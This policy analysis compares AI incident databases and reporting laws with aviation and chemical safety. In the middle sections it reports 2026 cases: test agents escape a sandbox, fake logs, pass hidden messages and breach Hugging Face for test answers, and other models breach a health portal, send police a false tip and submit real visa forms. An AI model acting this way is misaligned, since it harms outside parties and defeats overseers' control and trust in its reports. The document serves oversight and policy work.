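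The OECD gives two averages for the monitor, about 10 incidents and hazards a day (roughly 3,700 a year) and 30 a day (roughly 11,000 a year), and doesn't explain the difference. The AI Incident Database is much smaller. In late September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident 1697 and report 7977 as the newest. These numbers are not exact counts, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The copy that Richards and colleagues downloaded in March 2025 held 962 incidents, which suggests that editors have since added about 40 a month.

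At the OECD's lower figure, the monitor would add as many entries in four days as the editors do in a month. Some of the gap must come from hazards, which the database lists separately as issues, and some from duplicates. The figures reflect the two methods more than how often AI does harm.

### Uncertain dates, causes and duplicates

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven years of this work. Many of the difficulties it describes are rare in aviation investigations, because an air accident has a specific place and time.

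Their example of an uncertain date is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process. The harm has no obvious end either, since many of the children went into foster care. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to prefer the date of the event, then the date harm first occurred, then the date of a filing or first report, and to use the publication date only as a last resort. A chart of incidents per year therefore mixes several kinds of date. The counts for past years also change as editors add older incidents. In September 2026, for example, they added one from an October 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant arrested over his use of licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife.

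Counting incidents is equally awkward. A chatbot with millions of users may make the same mistake thousands of times. Paeth and colleagues also cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covered more than a dozen fatal crashes, and note that public reports of such crashes often lack the details needed to tell them apart. Journalists may describe a long disinformation campaign without giving enough detail about any single fake video. The 2026 guide lets editors record both a campaign and its individual episodes. That helps someone looking for a particular case, but anyone who adds up the records will count some harm twice.

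Some harms have no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. The editors included it as a harm to society, although it is hard to show that the recommendations harmed any one viewer. Aviation databases have no equivalent, because an event counts as an accident only if a person is injured, an aircraft is damaged or, in Europe, an aircraft is missing.

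The cause is often uncertain too. Outsiders rarely know which version of a model was running or how it was configured. The developer may not know either, if a customer has changed the system or the logs are missing. Even with full records, an editor must judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which is sometimes impossible. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy therefore marks each cause as "known" or "potential". CSET's classifiers wrote definitions and examples to make their judgements more consistent, but some differences remained.

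Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty should not stop anyone from recording AI incidents, because it has not stopped aviation. That is a fair argument for keeping a database, but the comparison overstates how similar the two fields are. Aviation investigators use flight recorders, radar and interviews to reduce the uncertainty before they publish, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors usually have only what others chose to publish.

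### Compared with an aviation record

The NTSB's ten pages on the San Francisco landing show what is missing:

| In the NTSB record | AI Incident Database | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline, partly to the second | A paragraph of about 500 characters, plus the attached reports | A description of any length |
| Make, age and engines of each aircraft | Product or model, if known | Name and version, optional |
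| Weather and phase of flight | No standard field for operating conditions | Task, autonomy and breadth of use, all optional |
| Radar data, recordings and crews' accounts | Public documents | Whatever the submitter attaches |
| Probable cause | None; editors record an alleged role for AI | The submitter's view of AI's role |
| Coded findings | Outside taxonomies, on some incidents | Tick-boxes for the model, its training data and misuse, all optional |

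Adding more fields would not close most of these gaps. An editor who added a field for the model's settings would usually have to leave it empty, because no one outside the company knows them. The NTSB can fill its fields because it has the authority and staff to collect the evidence. Neither AI collection has an equivalent of the NTSB's recommendations. The closest is the AI Incident Database's record of responses, which lists what people did after an incident but not what they should have done.

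The AI collections do have some advantages. They cover harms that no investigator would go out to examine, such as a false claim about drug use that an AI note-taking tool added to an Australian patient's medical record (incident 1695). They can also publish within days, while the San Francisco report took four years.

### A federation that has not formed

The 2022 identifier included a namespace so that countries, regulators and companies could each issue their own numbers and share their records across a network of databases. AIID was the only namespace at the time, but McGregor and colleagues were already adapting the database's software to support the network.

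In June 2026 McGregor wrote that this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He had named the organisation behind the database the Responsible AI Collaborative because he never meant it to work alone. He mainly blames liability, which discourages companies from keeping such records and governments from collecting them.

That explanation suggests that AI could borrow only so much from CVE, which lists flaws rather than harm. A record of harm can help the victim sue the developer, and a better numbering system does not change that. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse have also argued that security specialists and general safety specialists need different things from incident reports, and that forcing one group's methods on the other slows adoption.

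The common vocabulary has spread further than the data. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still calls them "issues". The OECD's framework, which drew partly on the database, has led to work on incident standards at the European standards body ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization. If companies and governments start to exchange records, their forms may at least be similar.

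## Would these reporting rules have caught the AI incidents of 2026?

Database editors who rely on news reports can record an incident only after it becomes public. A law can require companies to tell the authorities sooner, but most AI reporting rules in force in 2026 applied only after serious harm. Such rules miss incidents like four from that year, in which AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, broke into an Australian health portal, sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and filed visa applications on a live US government website. As far as the public record shows, none of these injured anyone. A reporting trigger modelled on aviation accident rules would have missed at least three of them. One modelled on chemical release rules would probably have caught all four, along with many events that no authority needs to hear about.

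### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. They must report any "serious incident", which in this law means one that has led, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
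- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article for consultation in September 2025.

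The other duty, in Article 55, already applies. It requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines and a category that matters for the 2026 cases, serious cybersecurity breaches. A breach can qualify even if nobody gets hurt. The category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model.

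California's law, California Legislature's *SB 53*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
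- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The United States has no federal reporting law. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that Congress has not defined an incident or decided who should investigate one. Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, about the visa applications. On 9 October, the task force's leaders responded by announcing that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". But they named no penalties for companies that fail to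 disclose incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | In force; the Code binds only its signatories |
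| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House demand | "Immediately" | No penalties named |

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started its 120-day working period (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process companies will use to report. A month later the process was still in development. By then the task force was urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's site.

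H.R. 9333, the bill that McGregor welcomed, would not fill the gap even if it passed, because it is voluntary. It would set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to collect and track AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). Representative Deborah Ross has offered a replacement text that is also voluntary (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so the House had almost certainly not voted on H.R. 9333 by then.

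### The breach of Hugging Face

In early summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. To measure this accurately, its staff switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software libraries from public repositories. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

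Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of the agents running at the time found a message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents left one another secret messages inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their activity logs.

The agents also used other people's computers. One staging point was an exposed connection belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI later reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two (Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*).

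Between 9 and 13 July, the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers. They used stolen credentials and a chain of software weaknesses to get into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own.

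Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent, but it did not yet know whose agents were involved. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the attack had come from its own test, as Arnold and Llerena recount in Lawfare. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and on a more capable, unreleased model. When KQED wrote about the case that week, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

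In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report. OpenAI had allowed them to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. The NTSB's findings on the Washington collision centred on the equivalent questions about the FAA. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, which OpenAI can't restrict in the same way.

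### Why California required no report

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives SB 53 reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

This is plainly right for three of the four categories. Nobody has alleged that the agents stole OpenAI's weights, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Under that rule, a company would not have to report agents that spent a month in a hospital's computers, as long as no patient was harmed.

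Whether the deception category applies is harder to decide. The law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so agents that fake their own logs during it are arguably deceiving their developer in a way the test was not designed to elicit. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the state would have to show that the faked logs revealed a *materially* higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties, and a company's lawyers could dispute that for a long time.

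SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been easier to apply. It would have given companies 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the hack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for a stronger SB 53.

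*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the policy research institute IAPS, concludes that the breach probably also falls below the reporting thresholds in New York and Illinois. It adds that even when a company must report, these laws require little more than a summary.

GovAI records that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it is less clear whether it had to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, except for tests in real-world conditions. That exemption could cover the unreleased model while it stayed inside OpenAI's network, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and both models reached the open internet. Under the Code of Practice, breaking into another company's live systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. The notice produced little that others could use. GovAI points out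 that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### A health portal, a false tip and twenty visa forms

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

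In July, an Anthropic model undergoing tests sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Police marked it as spam, but they also complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police department heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

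A lower threshold would not have prevented most of the delay these dates show, because it came before anyone at the company knew about the false tip. California's 15 days run from the day the company discovers an incident, and the EU Code's deadlines run from the day it becomes aware of one. If either rule had covered the false tip, Anthropic could probably have met the deadline and the police would still have waited until October. Chemical plants have gauges that show when a tank is losing chlorine, and AI developers need something equivalent before reporting deadlines can do much good.

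The visa case also involved an Anthropic model under test, which was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It submitted 20 incomplete applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official told Axios that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the applications to the department on 8 October. The task force said Anthropic's models had made "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which is a harsh way to describe using a public form for the wrong purpose.

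### The four cases under three triggers

Aviation and chemical safety offer three possible triggers for reporting AI incidents: harm, which defines an aviation accident; a high probability of an accident, which defines a serious incident in aviation; and the release of a hazardous substance. The closest AI equivalent to a release is an agent acting outside the environment or permissions its operator set.

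No authority has classified the four cases in this way, so the answers below are the author's own applications.

| Case | Harm done (aviation accident) | High probability of harm (aviation serious incident) | Escape from containment (chemical release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes, probably | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Depends on the access gained | Yes |
| Philadelphia tip | No | No | Probably |
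| Visa applications | No | No | Yes |

The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case under aviation's damage rule, which counts only damage that would normally need major repair. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the attack "caused real-world harm", and having to replace credentials and check or rebuild live servers is arguably similar to major repair. The other three incidents more clearly fall short. The Australian prime minister called the effects of the Medicare breach minor, the false tip went to spam, and the visa forms at most took officials some time.

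To judge whether an event had a high probability of harm, investigators using ICAO's method consider whether it could credibly have become an accident and whether the remaining defences were effective or limited. Developers all over the world download models from Hugging Face, and an agent with access to its live systems could have deleted or altered something many of them rely on, even by accident. OpenAI's filters were off, its isolation had failed and its staff had not stopped the attack, so the main remaining defence was Hugging Face's own security team, which is a limited defence. An investigator might still conclude that the probability was not high, because the agents were trying to get test answers and had no reason to break anything.

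For Medicare, the answer depends on whether the agent could have copied or changed patients' records, and on what would have stopped it. The Philadelphia tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, but the police had already marked it as spam and would normally look for other evidence before arresting anyone, so several defences would have had to fail together. An incomplete visa application would likewise do damage only if officials accepted it. Aviation rules would class both as ordinary incidents.

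**Escape from containment.** The Hugging Face case is the clearest, because OpenAI had built an isolated environment and the agents broke out of it. The Medicare agent entered a portal without permission. The visa model bypassed no access controls, since anybody can open the State Department's form, but it left the practice copy to which its operator had confined the task. The Philadelphia tip is less certain. If the model's understanding of the task was the only thing keeping it off the police website, the case is an escape only if instructions count as containment, and an engineer might object that an instruction in a prompt is too weak a barrier to count.

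The harm trigger catches at most one of the four cases, the probability trigger one or two, and the containment trigger three and probably the fourth. The containment trigger also requires less guesswork than the probability trigger, because investigators can check logs to see whether an agent reached a live website but can only estimate how close it came to causing a disaster. However, the containment trigger puts an incident involving twenty incomplete forms in the same category as a four-day attack by 700 agents. Chemical regulators avoid that problem by taking into account the weight of the chemical released.

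### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

US agencies have already written a definition that resembles the containment trigger. On 16 October 2026 NIST, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Hoefer explains that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

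The agencies exclude events caused mainly by an adversary, such as a web page with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. This helps investigators because a hijacked agent needs a different remedy from one that breaks the rules unprompted. The Hugging Face attack easily fits the definition of a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one too. A control *near miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies ask companies to take four voluntary steps: share reports of both incidents and near misses, keep tamper-proof logs, look for root causes, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

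Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival to H.R. 9333, would require developers of designated models to report some incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. They would have seven days from discovering an incident, and the reportable events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight (PYMNTS). In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours. An attempt to evade oversight is a lower threshold than an escape, and resembles the demands on safety systems that oil companies record under RP 754.

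The most detailed argument for such triggers predates the summer's incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. They reviewed the rules as they stood in April. Under their third criterion, three kinds of event go straight to the highest level of escalation, regardless of how much harm has followed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

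The theft of model weights shows why Gomez and colleagues think reporting rules shouldn't wait for harm. A thief can run a stolen model on private computers with its safeguards removed. The developer may notice the theft but can't see what the thief does next, and people who are later attacked may not know that a stolen model was involved. Gomez and colleagues argue that a reporting trigger should come before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result.

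They write that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred, and that California's only exception is the deception category. That is a fair reading of the two statutes, but the EU's Code of Practice already gives its signatories five days to report stolen weights. In California, the same theft would become reportable only if it caused a death or injury.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria by working through ten incidents, as in an emergency-planning exercise. Under the criteria, five incidents needed escalation, two were alerts and three needed no international response. One alert concerned a database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Researchers had gained access to it in under three minutes, and it exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was modest, and the case qualified as an alert only because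 the criteria include near misses.

The criteria did less well with an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which police in India had disrupted. The first step is to establish whether AI was a cause. Nobody had confirmed that it was, so the assessment stopped there. The designers picked and judged the ten test cases themselves, so the results don't show how well the criteria would work when officials apply them. Still, the criteria would have escalated the Hugging Face breach as a loss of the developer's control, without any argument about injuries.

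GovAI's September brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. For the 2026 cases, covering those stages matters at least as much as lowering the reporting threshold. The Hugging Face attack, the visa applications, the false tip and the break-ins from Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises all came from tests. A law that covered only products in customers' hands would miss all of them, however low its threshold. California receives summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those describe what a company thinks could happen rather than incidents that have happened.

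Two further recommendations respond to specific failures in July. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, which might have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. It also recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The faked logs show that even a faithfully preserved log can be false if the agent was able to edit it.

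### Too many reports

One objection to wider triggers is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. Wei and Heim use a working definition under which a near miss is any event that could have led to harm but did not. That suits a research paper, but it would also cover an agent that deletes the wrong file and restores it from a backup. Companies run so many agents that a small office receiving a report of every such event would have no time to read the important ones. The Washington collision showed that hundreds of accurate reports can go unread.

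Officials could limit the number of reports in several ways. The federal definition covers only "significant" uninstructed actions. Gomez and colleagues would group small incidents with the same root cause and assess them together, as EU financial rules already require for computer failures at banks. The twenty visa applications would then go into a single report about a model that looks for a live website when a practice copy fails. This is also the most useful way to describe them, because all twenty need the same fix.

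Some information doesn't need a formal report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, such as a developer briefing an agency on early findings from its own tests. The distinction is sensible, but it is also convenient for the Forum's members, who would decide what to share informally. According to Gomez and colleagues, AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, and they have the least reason to report it.

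### Vague thresholds

A rule that requires reports even when no harm is confirmed relies on words such as "significant", "materially" and "reasonably foreseeable", and the company that would have to report interprets them first. Aviation also uses a vague test, but an airline that plays down a serious incident risks being found out through radar records, controllers or its own pilots. In most AI incidents, though, the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

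Precise thresholds can exclude too many incidents. Almost nothing reaches California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both. Legal definitions can also be too vague to use. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act, someone has to list the relevant rights, decide what would breach each one and work out how that would appear in the developer's data.

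They prefer the EU's rules for computer failures in finance, which set moderate thresholds on several scales, including more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, two or more member states affected and losses above €100,000. A company would collect most of these figures anyway. The Hugging Face attack lasted four days, so it would meet the duration threshold, and a regulator would not have to decide whether it nearly caused a catastrophe.

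Vague reporting rules are harder to correct when the public can't see the reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law (California Legislature), with good reason, since a report may describe a flaw that others could exploit. But at the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have interpreted the rules narrowly.

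### What would an AI quantity be?

Basing reports on the amount released would solve both problems, but AI incidents have no equivalent amount to measure. AI law does use one quantity, the 10^26 training operations that bring a developer under SB 53. This threshold works like the tonnage that brings a chemical site under Seveso III, because both reflect how dangerous a release could be. Seveso III also has a threshold for the release itself, which makes a chlorine leak reportable at 1.25 tonnes, and AI law has no counterpart to it.

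The number of actions is the easiest measure of size to count. By this measure, the Hugging Face attack (17,600 actions) was 880 times as large as the visa case (20 submissions) and 17,600 times as large as the Philadelphia tip (one action). The order seems right, but the ratios mean very little. Many actions in a hacking campaign are harmless probes that fail, while a single successful command can wipe a database and a single false tip can lead armed officers to the wrong door. Chemical regulators deal with this by setting a separate quantity for each substance, but nobody has measured how dangerous each kind of action is the way toxicologists have measured poisons.

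The number of outside systems an agent enters without permission may be a better unit, especially if each is weighted by what the agent could do there. A regulator could require an immediate report when an agent gains the power to change anything on even one outside system, and a monthly total of systems where it could only read. Two of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents entered on the way to Hugging Face would count toward the monthly total. The visa and Philadelphia cases would not be reported under either rule, because the models used public forms and did not enter any system without permission. Covering those cases would take another rule, perhaps one for false statements to public authorities.

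Theft of model weights looks more like a chemical release, since a network monitor can measure how much of the file has left the network. But the harm from stolen weights doesn't rise steadily with the amount taken. Half a tank of chlorine is roughly half as dangerous as a full one, while half of a model's weights may be useless without the rest. A regulator could still use file size to set an early warning, such as requiring a report once 5% has left, because stealing a large file can take long enough for someone to stop it.

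## Which features of AI break the comparison, and do other industries fit better?

Regulators can set one reporting quantity for chlorine because a tonne of it is as poisonous at a waterworks as at a paper mill. The danger of an AI model depends on how it is used. The same model can suggest a recipe, advise a patient or break into a server, and it may do harm because it failed or because a user asked it to. Six such differences weaken the comparison with aviation and chemical plants, although the older industries have faced most of them in some form. Models that anyone can download raise a separate problem, because their developers can't see what people do with them. The regulators of pesticides, medicines and software flaws have more experience with some of these difficulties.

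### No single setting

McGregor accepts that AI differs from aviation because an AI incident database has to cover settings and failures that nobody foresaw. He gives three examples: a recognition system that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and criminals who used face-swapping software to get past a financial firm's identity checks. Investigating these would require knowledge of cameras, psychology and fraud respectively, a far wider range than aviation involves.

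Like AI safety, chemical safety has to deal with products that have many uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, bleaches pulp and goes into plastics. The EU's Seveso III directive largely ignores how a substance is used and applies wherever enough of it is present. That works because most of the danger comes from the substance itself. Much more of AI's danger depends on how it is used, so a rule that ignored use could be based only on the model's general power, as California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is.

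However, one office can take reports from many settings without having to understand them all. The National Response Center, the American hotline for chemical spills, also takes reports of railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. Wei and Heim write that it gives callers a single point of contact and passes each report to the agency responsible. An AI hotline could send the chatbot case to a health regulator and the face-swapping case to a financial one.

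The agencies would still need shared categories to compare cases. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a list of AI techniques drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list would make old and new records hard to compare. A list of harms should stay useful longer, because harms such as financial loss and injury predate transformers.

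### Harm that a user intends

General-purpose AI has helped criminals carry out a $25.6 million fraud and plan attacks with explosives, according to Wei and Heim. The models need not have malfunctioned in either case, because the criminals got the help they wanted.

Aviation and the chemical industry both deal with deliberate harm, but mostly outside their accident systems. Europe's definition of an aircraft accident excludes injuries inflicted by other people, and NASA passes pilots' reports of crimes to the Department of Justice. EU law requires sellers of chemicals used in home-made explosives to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Because the rule applies to purchases, a report can arrive before anyone has built a bomb.

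An AI developer could report suspicious accounts in the same way. But a shop sells strong hydrogen peroxide to a limited number of customers, while a developer would have to search millions of private conversations, many of them with novelists, students and security researchers who have good reasons to ask about crime.

Misuse also falls between two categories that reporting systems usually separate. Wei and Heim explain that safety measures protect outsiders from an AI system, while security measures protect the system from outsiders. A fraudster who asks a model to write a convincing email harms a third party without attacking the model, so the incident has no obvious place on a form that offers only "safety" and "security".

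Still, misuse tests a safeguard, and chemical companies have a way to record such tests. Under the oil industry's RP 754 standard, a demand on a safety system is a Tier 3 event whether or not the system works. A model's refusal to help with a bomb would count as such an event. Refusals would be far too numerous to send to a regulator, but Tier 3 records stay inside the company, and a developer could use them to see which safeguards were tested most often. If a safeguard failed and somebody got dangerous help, the case would go into a higher tier.

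### Harm with no clear moment

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to give healthy eating tips, after it reportedly gave advice that could harm users. Dixon and Frase cite the case as an example of an AI incident, but it is hard to say when the incident happened. A user might read the advice in March and eat too little until the summer, without the charity ever knowing.

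Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. For Tessa, the end could be the day the charity switched the chatbot off or the day the last affected user recovered. They add that companies may learn of some spread-out harms only if the people affected complain. Monitoring has gaps even for ordinary faults. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

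Aviation rarely has this problem. The chemical industry has it when workers fall ill years after breathing small amounts of a substance. Doctors and researchers find such illnesses by following workers' health over a long time, rather than through reports of major accidents. Neither industry offers much of a precedent for harm to rights, such as discrimination or unlawful surveillance. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems don't accept both safety and rights incidents, perhaps because rights violations used to come from people rather than technical systems.

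An incident record doesn't need the exact time of the harm. Reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, and a reporting deadline can run from the day somebody learns of the harm. The cause is harder to establish, because someone who asks a chatbot about an eating disorder may already be ill. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with patients, who may already be ill when they take a drug.

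### One flaw, many copies

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the crews' manual with the FAA's approval.

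The FAA soon knew that the danger lay in the design, not just in one aircraft. Five weeks after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated what would happen if nobody fixed the software. They assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for about 30 years and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. They predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

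The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. The second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, calls the FAA's decision gambling with the public's safety. It also argues that the analysts expected too much of pilots. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to the fault in a simulator, while FAA guidance assumed four.

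Aviation has a legal tool for dealing with a flaw that many copies of a design share. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use, and an operator who ignores it breaks the law on every flight. Chemical plants share parts more often than whole designs, so they are a weaker parallel to AI.

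AI copies are far more numerous than aircraft. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mentions that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. Every day, a flaw that harmed one in 100,000 of them would harm more than 40 people. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether such cases are one incident or many. Aviation counts both the accidents and the flaw behind them, so the 737 MAX counts as two accidents and one unsafe condition. The AI Incident Database does something similar with its variants.

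Running many copies from one place also has an advantage, because a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. By contrast, the MCAS repair was still unfinished 22 months after a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots, in November 2018, that it might take about six weeks. The developer doesn't have to be the only one who decides when to act. The European Commission has powers somewhat like the FAA's, and under the AI Act it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce such demands with fines.

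### Lessons that arrive late

AI developers may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study of how companies and outsiders test AI, raises a related objection to borrowing from aviation and clinical trials. AI capabilities change so quickly that the target of a pre-release check keeps shifting, and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

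Neither aviation nor the chemical industry has had to learn from products that are replaced as quickly as AI models. Anthropic's staff found the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only after they had disclosed break-ins by three other models, so a lesson specific to that version would have come too late. The Lion Air investigation took a year, but the FAA expected the aircraft to fly for 30 years, and chemical plants also run for decades.

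However, aviation regulators can act before an investigation ends. The FAA issued an emergency directive eight days after the Lion Air crash, reminding pilots how to respond if the aircraft's trim system ran away. But the FAA had deleted a reference to the MCAS software from a draft of the directive, so most crews first heard of it a few days later from a Boeing message to airlines.

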